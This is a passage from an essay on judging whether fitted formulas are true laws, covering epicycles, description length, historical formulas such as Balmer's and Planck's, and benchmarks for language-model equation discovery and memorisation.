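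The search never finds the law in either case, although its predictions may become excellent in the first. If the winning formula gets longer every time new data arrive, an auditor should suspect that the language lacks the right symbols. The law may also have no closed form, like the solutions of many differential equations.

Each hypothesis includes a description of the noise, so a mistake about the noise can also leave the true hypothesis impossible to express in the language. This probably happened with the artificial galaxy data. The winning formula encoded the residuals in an average of 4.1 fewer nats than the MOND formula that had generated the data. Over the ten artificial data sets, the total advantage was 41 nats, and stating the winner's form and constants would take only about half of that. By the no-hypercompression inequality, such a result would be very unlikely if the noise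 model were right.

The scoring method only approximates the effect of errors in the Newtonian acceleration, and Desmond and colleagues acknowledge a small bias in their fitted constants. They also expect that more measurements of the same kind would not make the generating formula rank first. The theorem implies that, if the noise model is correct, more data should eventually favor the generating formula over rivals that predict different measurements, but more data can extend a wrong formula's lead if the noise model is even slightly wrong.

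## Short formulas that fit the data without stating a law

More measurements of the same kind can make a formula's predictions excellent without making it a law. Astronomers relied on such formulas for well over a thousand years. They described each planet's motion with circles that carried other circles, and could usually predict its place in the sky to within a few degrees.

### Why circles can fit any orbit

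In this scheme a planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose center moves around a larger circle, the deferent. If one complex number z stands for a point in the plane, steady motion around a circle is z = ae^(ikt). The size of a gives the radius, its angle gives the starting position, and k is the speed. Placing one circle on the rim of another adds their terms, so n circles give

z(t) = a₁e^(ik₁t) + a₂e^(ik₂t) + … + aₙe^(ikₙt).

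When the speeds are whole-number multiples of one basic speed, this is a Fourier series, the usual way to build a repeating signal from simple oscillations. Gallavotti (2008), in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, shows that the two descriptions are equivalent and treats Greek astronomy as a search for Fourier coefficients.

Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), gives a proof that a finite number of circles can follow any continuous closed path of finite length as closely as one likes. His examples include a square orbit. For a planet that goes around a square at constant speed, the circles' radii are in the proportions 1, 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and so on. The fit is worst at the corners, where N circles miss by about 20%/N of the corner's distance from the center, so four circles miss by about 5% and twenty by about 1%.

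Since a combination of circles can fit a square, a good fit to a planet's path is little evidence of what moves the planet. The number of circles matters more. For 100 positions recorded at equal intervals, a combination of 100 circles can pass through every point. But describing those circles takes 200 numbers, a radius and a starting angle for each, which is as many as the coordinates, so the circles don't compress the data any more than the polynomial with 100 coefficients does.

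Real planets need far fewer circles, for a physical reason. On an ellipse with eccentricity e, the position measured from the sun is

z/a = e^(iM) − 3e/2 + (e/2)e^(2iM) + terms of order e²,

where a is half the longest diameter and M is an angle that grows steadily with time. (In the exponentials, e is the usual constant 2.718….) One main circle with its center moved off the sun, plus one small epicycle, leaves an error of at most about e²/2. For Mars, whose eccentricity is 0.093, that is 0.4% of the size of the orbit. *Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law via linear perturbation theory* (2008) derives epicycles from Newton's law of gravity. The circles therefore captured a real regularity, which is that planetary orbits are nearly circular, but an astronomer could not have read a force from them.

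Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, rejects as a myth the popular story that medieval astronomers added circle after circle to Ptolemy's system until Copernicus replaced it with something simpler. The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave each planet 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century. Gingerich recalculated the Alfonsine Tables, the thirteenth-century tables that later astronomers worked from, and found Ptolemy's original scheme, with a single epicycle for each outer planet and almost the same constants. He then used the tables to compute daily positions for three centuries. These closely matched the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of the early sixteenth century, so Stoeffler had added no circles either. Another historian, Evans, quoted in Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 14* (2025), also describes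 the planetary models behind the tables as standard Ptolemaic ones.

By Gingerich's count, Copernicus used 18 circles for motion along the zodiac and Ptolemy used 15, and the error for Mars could reach about 5° with either system. Gingerich still credits Copernicus with a profound simplification, because the new system fixed the sizes of the orbits relative to one another. Copernicus also replaced five of Ptolemy's circles, one for each planet and all turning in step with the sun, with a single orbit for the Earth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists several senses in which a theory can be simpler, including fewer entities, fewer adjustable constants and a more unified explanation. Copernicus's system was simpler in only some of these senses, and a count of circles doesn't measure them.

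### What a shared law saves

Description length can measure unification. Suppose that Alice describes the orbits of six planets and that each constant takes 15 bits. If she fits each planet separately with circles, she needs 12 constants per planet. If she uses a law of gravity, she states the law in 60 bits, adds one constant for the sun's pull, and gives six orbital elements per planet: the size and shape of the orbit, three angles for its orientation, and the planet's position at some starting time. (The numbers are invented, and both descriptions fit equally well.)

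| | Separate fits (bits) | Shared law (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0 | 60 |
| Shared constant | 0 | 15 |
| Constants for six planets | 6 × 12 × 15 = 1,080 | 6 × 6 × 15 = 540 |
| Total | 1,080 | 615 |

The shared law saves 465 bits. It would save only 15 bits for a single planet, but each additional planet adds 90. The table slightly understates the saving because it leaves out the bits needed to tell Bob how the circles work.

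Most of the saving comes from Alice needing six fewer constants per planet, since the law rules out most of the paths that 12 constants could describe. Sharing one constant among all the planets saves only 75 of the 465 bits, since her message would take 690 bits with a separate value for each planet. But the claim that they share it is risky, because nothing about separate orbits requires this. The constant is proportional to D³/P², which BACON found to be the same for every planet. If five planets had unrelated values, the chance that all of them would match the sixth to 15 bits would be 1 in 2^75.

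The philosopher Wayne Myrvold proposes that a theory unifies facts when it makes them informative about one another. In Alice's example, Mars's orbit gives the shared constant, which can then be used to calculate Jupiter's period from its distance from the Sun. In *Discussion*, a reply to Myrvold, Forster agrees that this is an important feature of unified theories but thinks that predictive accuracy better explains its value.

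### Do simpler theories predict better?

Forster had already defended that view with Elliott Sober. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994), they based it on the theorem behind the Akaike information criterion. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Fitted constants partly follow the noise. On the sample, they fit better than the best possible values by an average of half a nat per constant.
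2. On a new sample of the same kind, they fit worse than the best possible values by half a nat per constant.
3. The fit to the first sample therefore overstates the expected fit to the second by one nat per constant.

A theory with fewer constants loses less in this way. The shared law has 37 constants and the separate fits have 72, so if both fit the old data equally well, the law should fit a new data set of the same size better by 35 nats, or about 50 bits. This is much less than 465 bits because the penalty in Akaike's criterion, unlike the one in description length, depends only on the number of constants.

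*Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (2022) examines a difficulty that Forster and Sober themselves raised. A straight line y = ax + b has two adjustable constants. Once someone has fitted it and found y = 2.317x + 0.482, that single line can count as a theory of its own, with no adjustable constants and the same fit. Akaike's criterion would then prefer it, although the predictions are the same. The paper's answer is to compare only models that one has reason to consider independently of the current data. Under description length, renaming the constants does not shorten the message, because Alice has to send 2.317 and 0.482 whether she calls them fitted constants or part of the theory.

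A second objection is that Akaike's theorem covers only new measurements taken under the same conditions as the old ones. It gives no guarantee about how well a formula will predict the results of an experiment that nobody has tried, and people often want a law for that purpose.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly doubts that simplicity is a sign of truth, but he argues that preferring the simplest hypothesis compatible with the data is the most efficient way to reach the truth, whatever it turns out to be. Suppose the question is how many circles a planet's motion requires, and the smaller circles show up only in precise data. An astronomer who always gives the smallest number that fits the data changes her answer only when a new circle appears. If she answers "three" when the data show only one, and no more appear for a long time, she will eventually have to go back to "one". The second and third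 circles may then appear and force two more changes. Starting with the simplest answer minimizes the number of changes in the worst case.

Kelly's argument gives an auditor a reason to work with the shorter formula for now, but it does not give a probability that the formula is true. On this view, it would be reasonable to keep θ₀x² until better chronometer data rule it out, but its shortness would not be a finding about the universe.

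### Formulas that came before their explanation

Some short formulas became part of physics years before anyone could explain them. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the four visible wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

λ = B m²/(m² − 4), with m = 3, 4, 5, 6 and B = 3,645.6 ångströms.

It matched the measurements to within about 0.1 ångström. A century earlier, Johann Titius and Johann Bode had published a rule for the planets' distances from the sun, in units of the Earth's distance:

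a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn.

The Titius–Bode rule gives a planet's distance from the Sun, in astronomical units, as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n, where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth and so on. It matched all six planets known when it was proposed to within about 5%. However, Mercury needed an exception, with the second term set to zero, and no known planet had n = 3.

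A rough count for each formula, using k log₂ n bits for its form, gives this comparison:

| Cost in bits | Balmer, four lines | Titius–Bode, six planets |
|---|---|---|
| Data without the formula | 60 | 31 |
| Form | 27 | 16 |
| Constants | 15 | 10 |
| Exceptions | 0 | 5 |
| Residuals | 6 | 0 |
| Saving | 11 | about 0 |

(The count records wavelengths to 0.1 ångström between 4,000 and 7,000, and planetary distances in steps of 10% between 0.3 and 12.)

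Balmer's formula saves few bits too. If Alice also states the formula's length and picks its symbols from a set of eight, the saving falls from 11 bits to about 2. So a bit count on the original data would not have shown convincingly that either formula was more than a coincidence.

New data distinguished between them. Astronomers had measured further hydrogen lines in the ultraviolet light of stars, and Balmer's formula matched these to about one part in a thousand. This saved around 8 bits per line, so ten lines would save about 80. The formula can also be written as 1/λ = R(1/4 − 1/m²), with R = 4/B. Keeping R fixed and replacing the 4 in 1/4 with other square numbers gave further series of hydrogen lines. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived the formula from a model of the atom. He calculated B from the charge and mass of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's constant, so physicists who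 knew those quantities no longer had to treat B as a separate fact.

The Titius–Bode rule did well at first. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 at 19.2 astronomical units from the Sun, where the rule gives 19.6. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres at 2.77, close to the 2.8 that the rule gives for the gap between Mars and Jupiter. With eight bodies the rule saved about 14 bits, although stating its length and symbols would use about 12 of them. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, lies at 30.1, where the rule gives 38.8, and Ceres is one of many asteroids spread over a wide belt. The rule may still reflect something, because planets on stable orbits can't be too close together, so we should expect some regular spacing. But no accepted theory yields its constants.

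Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body needed much less time to prove itself. The formula in use, Wien's, gave the intensity at frequency ν and temperature T as aν³/e^(bν/T). It worked at high frequencies, but in 1900 new measurements at low frequencies disagreed with it. Planck combined thermodynamic reasoning with the new results and arrived at

aν³/(e^(bν/T) − 1).

The additional "−1" in Planck's formula takes about 10 bits to state. Where bν/T equals 1, Wien's formula is 37% too low, so a single measurement there with a 5% error would take about 39 more bits to encode with Wien's formula than with Planck's. That one measurement would have been enough to make the total bit count lower for Planck's formula.

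It would not have revealed that energy comes in packets, which Planck assumed two months later to derive the formula. Desmond calls the blackbody formula the most notable case of scientists reaching a law partly by fitting curves, and notes that quantum mechanics later supplied its theoretical basis. The constants a and b provided additional evidence, because Planck used them to calculate the charge of the electron to within about 3% of the modern value, although nobody had measured an electron to obtain the constants.

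### A neural network trained on orbits

Like epicycles, a machine learning model can predict orbits very well without any law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance.

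The researchers wanted to know whether the network represented the motion in Newton's terms, by the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. They reasoned that a network that did would quickly learn any new task that depends on those quantities. They trained it a little further on 100 small data sets, each built from a simple function of the Newtonian quantities, and looked at how it extended each function to new cases. The network often treated orbits in very different states alike and orbits in similar states differently.

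They then trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet and used PySR to find a formula for its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
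| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

As a control, they replaced the network with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered the correct law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the search itself could find the law.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas show that the network's force predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they are poor evidence that it used any of the laws in the table. PySR returns a short formula for any data, including poor predictions, and it is likely to return a different one for each sample. In the simulations, a planet has at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so if the formulas use solar masses, either the second or the fifth is practically a constant, depending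 on whether m₁ or m₂ is the planet's mass.

A smaller test covered three language models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the orbits of five solar systems and ten force values per system, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the question was only whether models had so far made the leap from prediction to understanding.

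*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbors, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs, which stopped small errors from building up over a long prediction. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and tested how well linear readouts of its internal activity could recover various quantities.

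| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

(R² is 1 when the readout recovers the quantity perfectly.)

With a long view of the past, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With only two positions it computes something close to Newton's force. The second result is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives

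next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (force/mass) × Δt².

A network that is given only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing the force. The researchers chose that limit because they already knew Newton's equation needs two positions, and they also had to know which quantities to look for. An AI system studying an unknown law could not rely on either piece of knowledge.

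The networks that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions because they could average out noise over many positions, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's. Description length could not have decided between them from these data either. For one planet around a fixed sun, Kepler's laws and Newton's law give exactly the same positions, so the residuals are identical and only the length of each statement differs. Telling the laws apart requires data from situations where their predictions differ.

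### Tests that separate a law from a fit

The most familiar test is prediction outside the range of the fitted data. Balmer's formula passed this test in the ultraviolet, but Wien's failed it at low frequencies and the Titius–Bode rule failed it at Neptune. Newton's law passed when Urbain Le Verrier used it to calculate the position of an unseen planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and observers found Neptune within 1° of that position. Testing outside the fitted range matters because competing formulas can agree closely within it, as x^x and the standard law of cosmic expansion do at low redshift.

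A formula can also fail on a quantity it wasn't fitted to. Ptolemy's lunar model predicted the moon's direction accurately, but as Gallavotti notes, it also implied large changes in the moon's distance. If the distance changed that much, the moon would look almost twice as wide at some times as at others, and it doesn't. A description length computed only from directions would not have revealed this error.

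Philosophers disagree about why a successful prediction should count for more than fitting the same data afterwards. *State of the field*, a review of work on novel prediction, reports that in the current debate data count as novel if the scientists did not use them to construct the theory, even if the data already existed. Coding gives one reason to value such data. If Alice fixed her formula before the new measurements arrived, Bob already has it and she does not need to send it again. The no-hypercompression inequality then applies to the new data alone, and no bits have to be subtracted for the formula or for the millions of others that a program tried. The 8 bits that Balmer's formula saved on each ultraviolet line were therefore stronger evidence than the 11 it saved on the four original lines. It is harder to check that an AI system did not use the supposedly new data, because a language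 model may have read about them during training.

A more demanding test is whether a formula still holds when someone intervenes to change one of its variables. A formula linking barometer readings to storms would compress weather records, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. The battery formula that LLM-PySR found has the same limitation. It predicts lifetime from a shift in the discharge curve, but the data do not show that a battery would last longer if an engineer changed that shift directly.

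If something made a planet on a circular orbit move 10% faster, Newton's law implies that its new orbit would be an ellipse with a longest diameter 27% greater and a period 42% longer, using the same constant for the sun. With epicycles, the radii and speeds would all need fitting again, because the old values give no rule for finding the new ones. Gallavotti makes a related point about Greek astronomy, which worked entirely from observed motions and had no way to describe planets with different orbits. After Newton, it became natural to ask what would happen if Jupiter's orbit were twice as large. In simulated worlds, an auditor can use similar interventions to test AI systems, some of which predict well but give the wrong explanation.

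When nobody can intervene, as in most of astronomy, an auditor can check whether the same constants work in other systems. Jupiter's moons share their own value of D³/P², which depends on Jupiter's mass instead of the sun's, but the gravitational constant is the same in both systems. If a constant fitted in one system matches an independent measurement in another to 15 bits, the odds against coincidence are about 33,000 to 1. The orbit-trained network failed a version of this test because no single law covered all five samples, as one should have.

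GraphED's materials share only the form of an equation, which is weaker evidence of a law. A flexible form could also fit several materials if each had its own constants, just as one epicycle and one deferent roughly fit several planets. The case for a law would be stronger if the constants for a new material could be calculated from separately measured properties, because the formula would then have to predict that material's behavior without fitting.

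## Rewritten and synthetic equations as a test against recall

A language model may have learned a formula in training, before it receives any data. For example, if a table's columns are labeled as the energy, mass, driving frequency, natural frequency and amplitude of an oscillator, a model trained on the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* can write E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x² from the labels alone. The formula then compresses the table enormously, and the no-hypercompression inequality still applies because the model fixed the formula before it received the numbers. The saved bits are good evidence that the formula holds for the table, but no evidence that the system worked it out from the table. They therefore give an auditor no reason to expect the system to succeed on data whose law nobody has published.

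### Signs of recall on the Feynman equations

Researchers have long tested equation-discovery programs on a collection of about 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures*, first assembled for AI Feynman. *LLM-SR* (2024), which introduced the system of that name, reports two signs that language models remember these equations. The first is that the equations have low perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and its logarithm is the average of −ln p per token, where p is the probability the model gives the token. An equation with low perplexity therefore already has a short description under the model's own probabilities. The second sign is that LLM-SR, using GPT-3.5, reached a low error on the Feynman problems within very few rounds, and often in one.

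In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same sudden drop in error when they simply sampled formulas from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Easy equations would also produce a fast drop. But systems did considerably worse on rearranged Feynman equations than on original ones with the same number of nodes, so length does not explain the difference.

### How LLM-SRBench makes its problems

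Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SRBench to make recall harder. It has 239 problems, each with data and a description of the variables. In 111 of them (LSR-Transform), the equations are rearranged physics equations. The other 128 (LSR-Synth) add invented terms to known models, with 36 problems in chemistry, 24 in biology, 43 in physics and 25 in materials science.

To make a rearranged problem, a program picks one of the inputs and solves the equation for it. The oscillator equation becomes

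m = 4E / ((ω² + ω₀²)x²),

and the system has to find the mass from the energy, frequencies and amplitude. The 100 original equations gave 471 candidates. Computer algebra could not solve 53 of them, and another 307 were much longer than the originals, which left 111. Shojaee and colleagues say they also excluded problems that Llama-3.1-8B could solve without data. Their counts attribute every removal to the other two filters, however, so it is unclear how many problems this check caught.

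One of the synthetic problems concerns the rate at which a chemical's concentration A changes:

dA/dt = −kA² + k_z A²/(βA⁴ + 1).

The first term is ordinary second-order kinetics, in which molecules react in pairs. The second is an invented saturation effect that grows as A² at low concentrations and shrinks as 1/A² at high ones. GPT-4o proposed both the known and the invented terms. A numerical solver then had to find a solution that neither diverged nor stayed constant. GPT-4o also had to judge the problem novel, and two subject experts reviewed the equations and plots.

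The data for reactions, populations and oscillators are 5,000 points from a simulation that runs from time 0 to 60. The last 500 points test predictions outside the training range, as do the highest temperatures for materials. The rearranged problems have no such test, so *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) leaves them out.

The benchmark uses three measures:

- **Symbolic accuracy** is the share of problems on which the system finds the right form of equation, ignoring the values of constants. GPT-4o is the judge, and it agreed with human judges on 123 of 130 sampled problems.
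- **Accuracy to a tolerance** is the share of problems on which every test prediction falls within a set percentage of the true value, such as 10%.
- **Normalized error** is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values.

### What systems scored in 2025

Shojaee and colleagues tested LLM-SR and two other systems that use language models, LaSR and SGA. LaSR has the model summarize what good formulas have in common and uses the summaries to guide a search like PySR's. In SGA, the model proposes forms and a simulation fits their constants. Each system could call its language model up to 1,000 times per problem. The table gives the best symbolic accuracy, then the best accuracy to within 10%, across three language models.

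| Problems | LLM-SR (%) | LaSR (%) | SGA (%) | PySR, no language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged | 31.5 / 39.6 | 12.6 / 50.5 | 9.9 / 8.1 | 8.1 / 56.8 |
| Chemistry | 11.1 / 66.7 | 2.8 / 38.9 | 0 / 16.7 | 0 / 41.7 |
| Biology | 25.3 / 58.3 | 8.3 / 20.8 | 4.2 / 12.5 | 0 / 25.0 |
| Physics | 9.9 / 36.4 | 9.9 / 31.8 | 4.5 / 9.1 | 4.5 / 29.6 |
| Materials | 20.2 / 88.3 | 28.1 / 72.0 | 0 / 36.1 | 0 / 68.0 |

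The paper's headline figure of 31.5% covers only the rearranged problems, and LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini solved 35 of them. Weighting that system's scores by the number of problems in each field gives about 13.5% on the synthetic problems and 22% on the whole benchmark.

On the rearranged problems, LLM-SR's success varied with the language model. It found the right form 31.5% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 30.6% with Llama-3.1-8B and 10.8% with GPT-3.5-turbo. When the models wrote formulas from the descriptions alone, they scored 7.2%, 3.6% and 2.1%, respectively. Most of LLM-SR's successes therefore depended on the data, at least with these models, which are weak by current standards.

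PySR is not given the descriptions, so it cannot recall anything from them. It made the most accurate predictions on the rearranged problems but rarely found the right form, which Shojaee and colleagues attribute to its lack of scientific knowledge. A later test makes this explanation doubtful. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) ran PySR with many iterations and a long list of operators, and its symbolic accuracy was higher than both LLM-SR's 31.5% and the 35.1% from a single run of KeplerAgent, the paper's own system. KeplerAgent reached 42.3% when the researchers kept the best of three runs.

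### Accurate predictions from the wrong formula

Later systems have improved much more at prediction than at finding the right equation. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) used a stricter tolerance of 1%, after dropping the worst 5% of test points. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the system met that tolerance on 63.6% of the synthetic problems, but its best symbolic accuracy with any model was 7.75%, or ten problems out of 129 (the public data set has one more physics problem than the paper). *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (May 2026) still found symbolic accuracy below 10% for the methods it compared.

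Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (October 2026), reached 65.4% at the 1% tolerance with a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *AutoSR* (2026) reports finding equivalent formulas for all six of the rearranged problems its researchers selected, in 6 to 16 minutes each. Six selected problems are too few to estimate a success rate.

A 1% tolerance is loose for data without noise. If a table records each value to ten digits, a formula accurate to 1% predicts only about the first two. Encoding the other eight takes about 27 bits per value, or more than 100,000 bits for the 4,000 training points, while the exact formula leaves no digits to encode. Description length would therefore easily distinguish the two formulas, although both pass the test.

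The way the benchmark generates its data causes a harder problem. In the simplest reaction, dA/dt = −kA, the concentration falls from its starting value A₀ as A₀e^(−kt), so in a single run the rate also equals −kA₀e^(−kt) at every moment. A system that receives both A and t can return either formula. Both fit perfectly, including at the later times held out for testing, but only −kA matches the answer key. That formula also has a shorter description because it has one fewer constant, but the data from a single run can't show which formula is correct. Adding a second run from a different starting concentration would distinguish them.

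Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*. They counted a formula as a strict numerical success if its normalized error was below 10⁻⁸ both inside and outside the training range. Their best-known method met that standard on 39.5% of the synthetic problems but found the right form on only 19.8%. Very close approximations could also explain part of the gap, as could the requirement that a language-model judge accept a formula in all ten votes.

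### Can a system still pass by recall?

Rearranging an equation does not change its content. A model that has memorized the oscillator equation needs one line of algebra to solve it for m. Given the original equation, 2 bits are enough to specify which of the four inputs to solve for (a later section calculates such description lengths in general). The system could also treat E as the output again, fit the familiar equation, and then solve for m. *A-SR* (2026) acknowledges that the rearranged equations can keep recognizable patterns and that the descriptions still provide useful hints.

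Xia and colleagues suspected recall and dropped the rearranged problems after SR-Scientist reached a small error on nearly half of them in its first iteration. This is weaker evidence of recall than it seems. One iteration allows up to 25 rounds of analyzing data and testing formulas, so a capable search could also succeed that quickly. A more direct check is to give a current model the problem descriptions without the data, as a later section does for real research data. The low scores from 2025 do not settle whether current models use recall, because newer models are much better at algebra.

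Nobody can recall a synthetic equation that did not exist before the benchmark, but the invented terms are often scientifically arbitrary. One chemistry problem is

dA/dt = −kA + k_w cos(ln(A + 1)).

When none of the chemical is left, the cosine equals 1 and the equation gives a production rate of k_w. A chemist might interpret this as a steady inflow, but would have no reason to expect its strength to follow the cosine of a logarithm, so scientific knowledge is of little help in guessing such a term. The rearranged problems can also be unnatural. Shojaee and colleagues note that solving for the mass answers a practical engineering question, whereas solving for a frequency can give an expression with no intuitive physical meaning.

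The invented terms also repeat. The 36 chemistry equations use only seven of them, and 14 of the equations contain the sine or cosine of ln(A + 1). *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) similarly criticizes the benchmark's tasks as variations on a limited set of formula families.

Yao and colleagues tested how much a system needs to know to solve these problems. Their program had a fixed list of terms, such as powers, sines, exponentials and simple products of the variables. It built a formula from at most five terms, adding one at a time and refitting the constants after each addition. It used no language model and no variable names. The researchers then replaced or extended the list with terms proposed by a language model.

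| Source of terms | Within 1% (%) | Right form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7 | 19.8 |
| Language model, real variable names and description | 49.8 | 8.1 |
| Language model, anonymous variables | 41.1 | 2.7 |
| Fixed list and language model with real names | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Polynomials only | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| Polynomials and language model with real names | 58.1 | 10.1 |

The fixed list did better than SR-Scientist on both measures, although the two had different computing budgets. The synthetic equations are sums of a few familiar terms, which suits a program that builds formulas by addition. Such a program can therefore score well on them without recall or scientific knowledge. Names and descriptions raised the language model's symbolic accuracy from about three or four problems to about ten, but they made no difference once the fixed list was available, because the list already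 contained most of the useful terms.

The 2025 paper prints the synthetic equations in an appendix, so any model trained since then may have them in its training data and solve them by recall. An auditor could check for this by generating new problems with the same recipe and testing whether a system does worse on them than on the published ones.

A system can also learn the benchmark's style without seeing its answers. Xia and colleagues used the same recipe to make 1,024 practice problems and removed equations too similar to those in the benchmark. Training on the rest raised one model's score at the 1% tolerance from 32.3% to 40.9%. Li and colleagues used the practice problems to tune the instructions and workflow around a model without retraining it, which raised its score from 5.4% to 65.4%. Some of that gain came from fixing a poor starting design, since PySR alone scored 32.8% in their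 tests. Some may have come from learning which kinds of terms to expect, and checking whole equations for duplicates does not prevent that.

### Little-known equations from particle physics

Makke and Chawla (2025), in *Phy-SRBench*, use real equations that are less famous. These are differential cross-sections, which describe how likely colliding particles are to scatter in each direction. When an electron and a positron turn into a pair of muons, the cross-section is

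(α²/4s)(1 + cos²θ),

where s is the square of the collision energy, θ is the scattering angle and α is about 1/137. Physicists also write it as (α²/2s)(t² + u²)/s², where t and u are combinations of energy and angle. The benchmark can therefore pose one law in several forms without inventing anything. The second form has more than one right answer, though, because s + t + u = 0 at these energies and a formula can replace any of the three variables with the other two.

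Makke and Chawla tried PySR and NeSymReS, a neural network trained on artificial equations, on four scattering processes, each in three sets of variables. Neither program recovered any of the cross-sections. The raw errors can look small because the cross-sections themselves are small. For the muon process, one wrong formula had a mean squared error of 1.34 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the factor α²/4s is only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ when s = 1, and its square is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the typical error was about as large as the cross-section.

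Makke and Chawla say the equations are "not necessarily memorized" by language models. But they took the equations from a 1984 textbook for an introductory course, and a model trained on that book could produce the muon formula from the name of the process. Neither program they tested takes descriptions as input, so the results show that the equations are hard to find from data, but not whether a language model has memorized them.

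## Altered physical laws and invented worlds as a test against recall

A model that remembers a rearranged Feynman equation still gets the right answer, because the equation is still true. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps by giving newer models the rearranged problems from LLM-SRBench without any data. GPT-4.1 wrote the right equation for 35.1% of them, compared with 7.2% for the best model in the original test.

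Changing the physics removes the advantage of recall. In a simulated world where gravity weakens with the 1.5th power of distance, a model that answers from memory will be wrong, so a correct formula must depend on the data. Most of these benchmarks also let the model act as an agent, choosing its own experiments and seeing the results before it chooses the next ones.

### NewtonBench: familiar laws with changed parts

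NewtonBench starts from 12 known laws, one for each area of physics it covers. Zheng and colleagues altered each law in three different ways and then altered each result twice more, which gave easy, medium and hard versions. Here is one series for gravity and one for refraction, the bending of light between two materials:

| Version | Gravity | Refraction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gm₁m₂/r² | arcsin(n₁ sin θ/n₂) |
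| Easy | Gm₁m₂/r^1.5 | arccos(n₁ sin θ/n₂) |
| Medium | G(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 | arccos(n₁ cos θ/n₂) |
| Hard | G(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 | arccos(n₁² cos θ/n₂) |

When an alteration makes the units inconsistent, the constant is given new units so that the equation still balances. There are 108 altered laws, each in three experimental settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses the inputs and observes the law's output. In the other two, the law is one step in a larger system. To study the speed of sound, for example, the agent sends a pulse toward a wall and sees only the time t until the echo returns. It knows that t = 2d/v, where d is the distance to the wall, so it can calculate the speed v and then look for the law that determines v. The agent can run up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 sets of inputs in each.

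The main score is again symbolic accuracy, as judged by a language model. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs. The table gives the scores of the 11 models tested in 2025. The hardest setting combines hard laws with the most complex systems.

| Model | All tasks (%) | Hardest setting (%) | All tasks, with code tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9 | 40.3 | 73.3 |
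| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 16.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1 | 4.9 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6 | 5.6 | 40.9 |
| o4-mini | 47.8 | 2.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4 | 2.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | 0.7 | 33.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.5 | 0 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9 | 0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1 | 0 | 14.7 |

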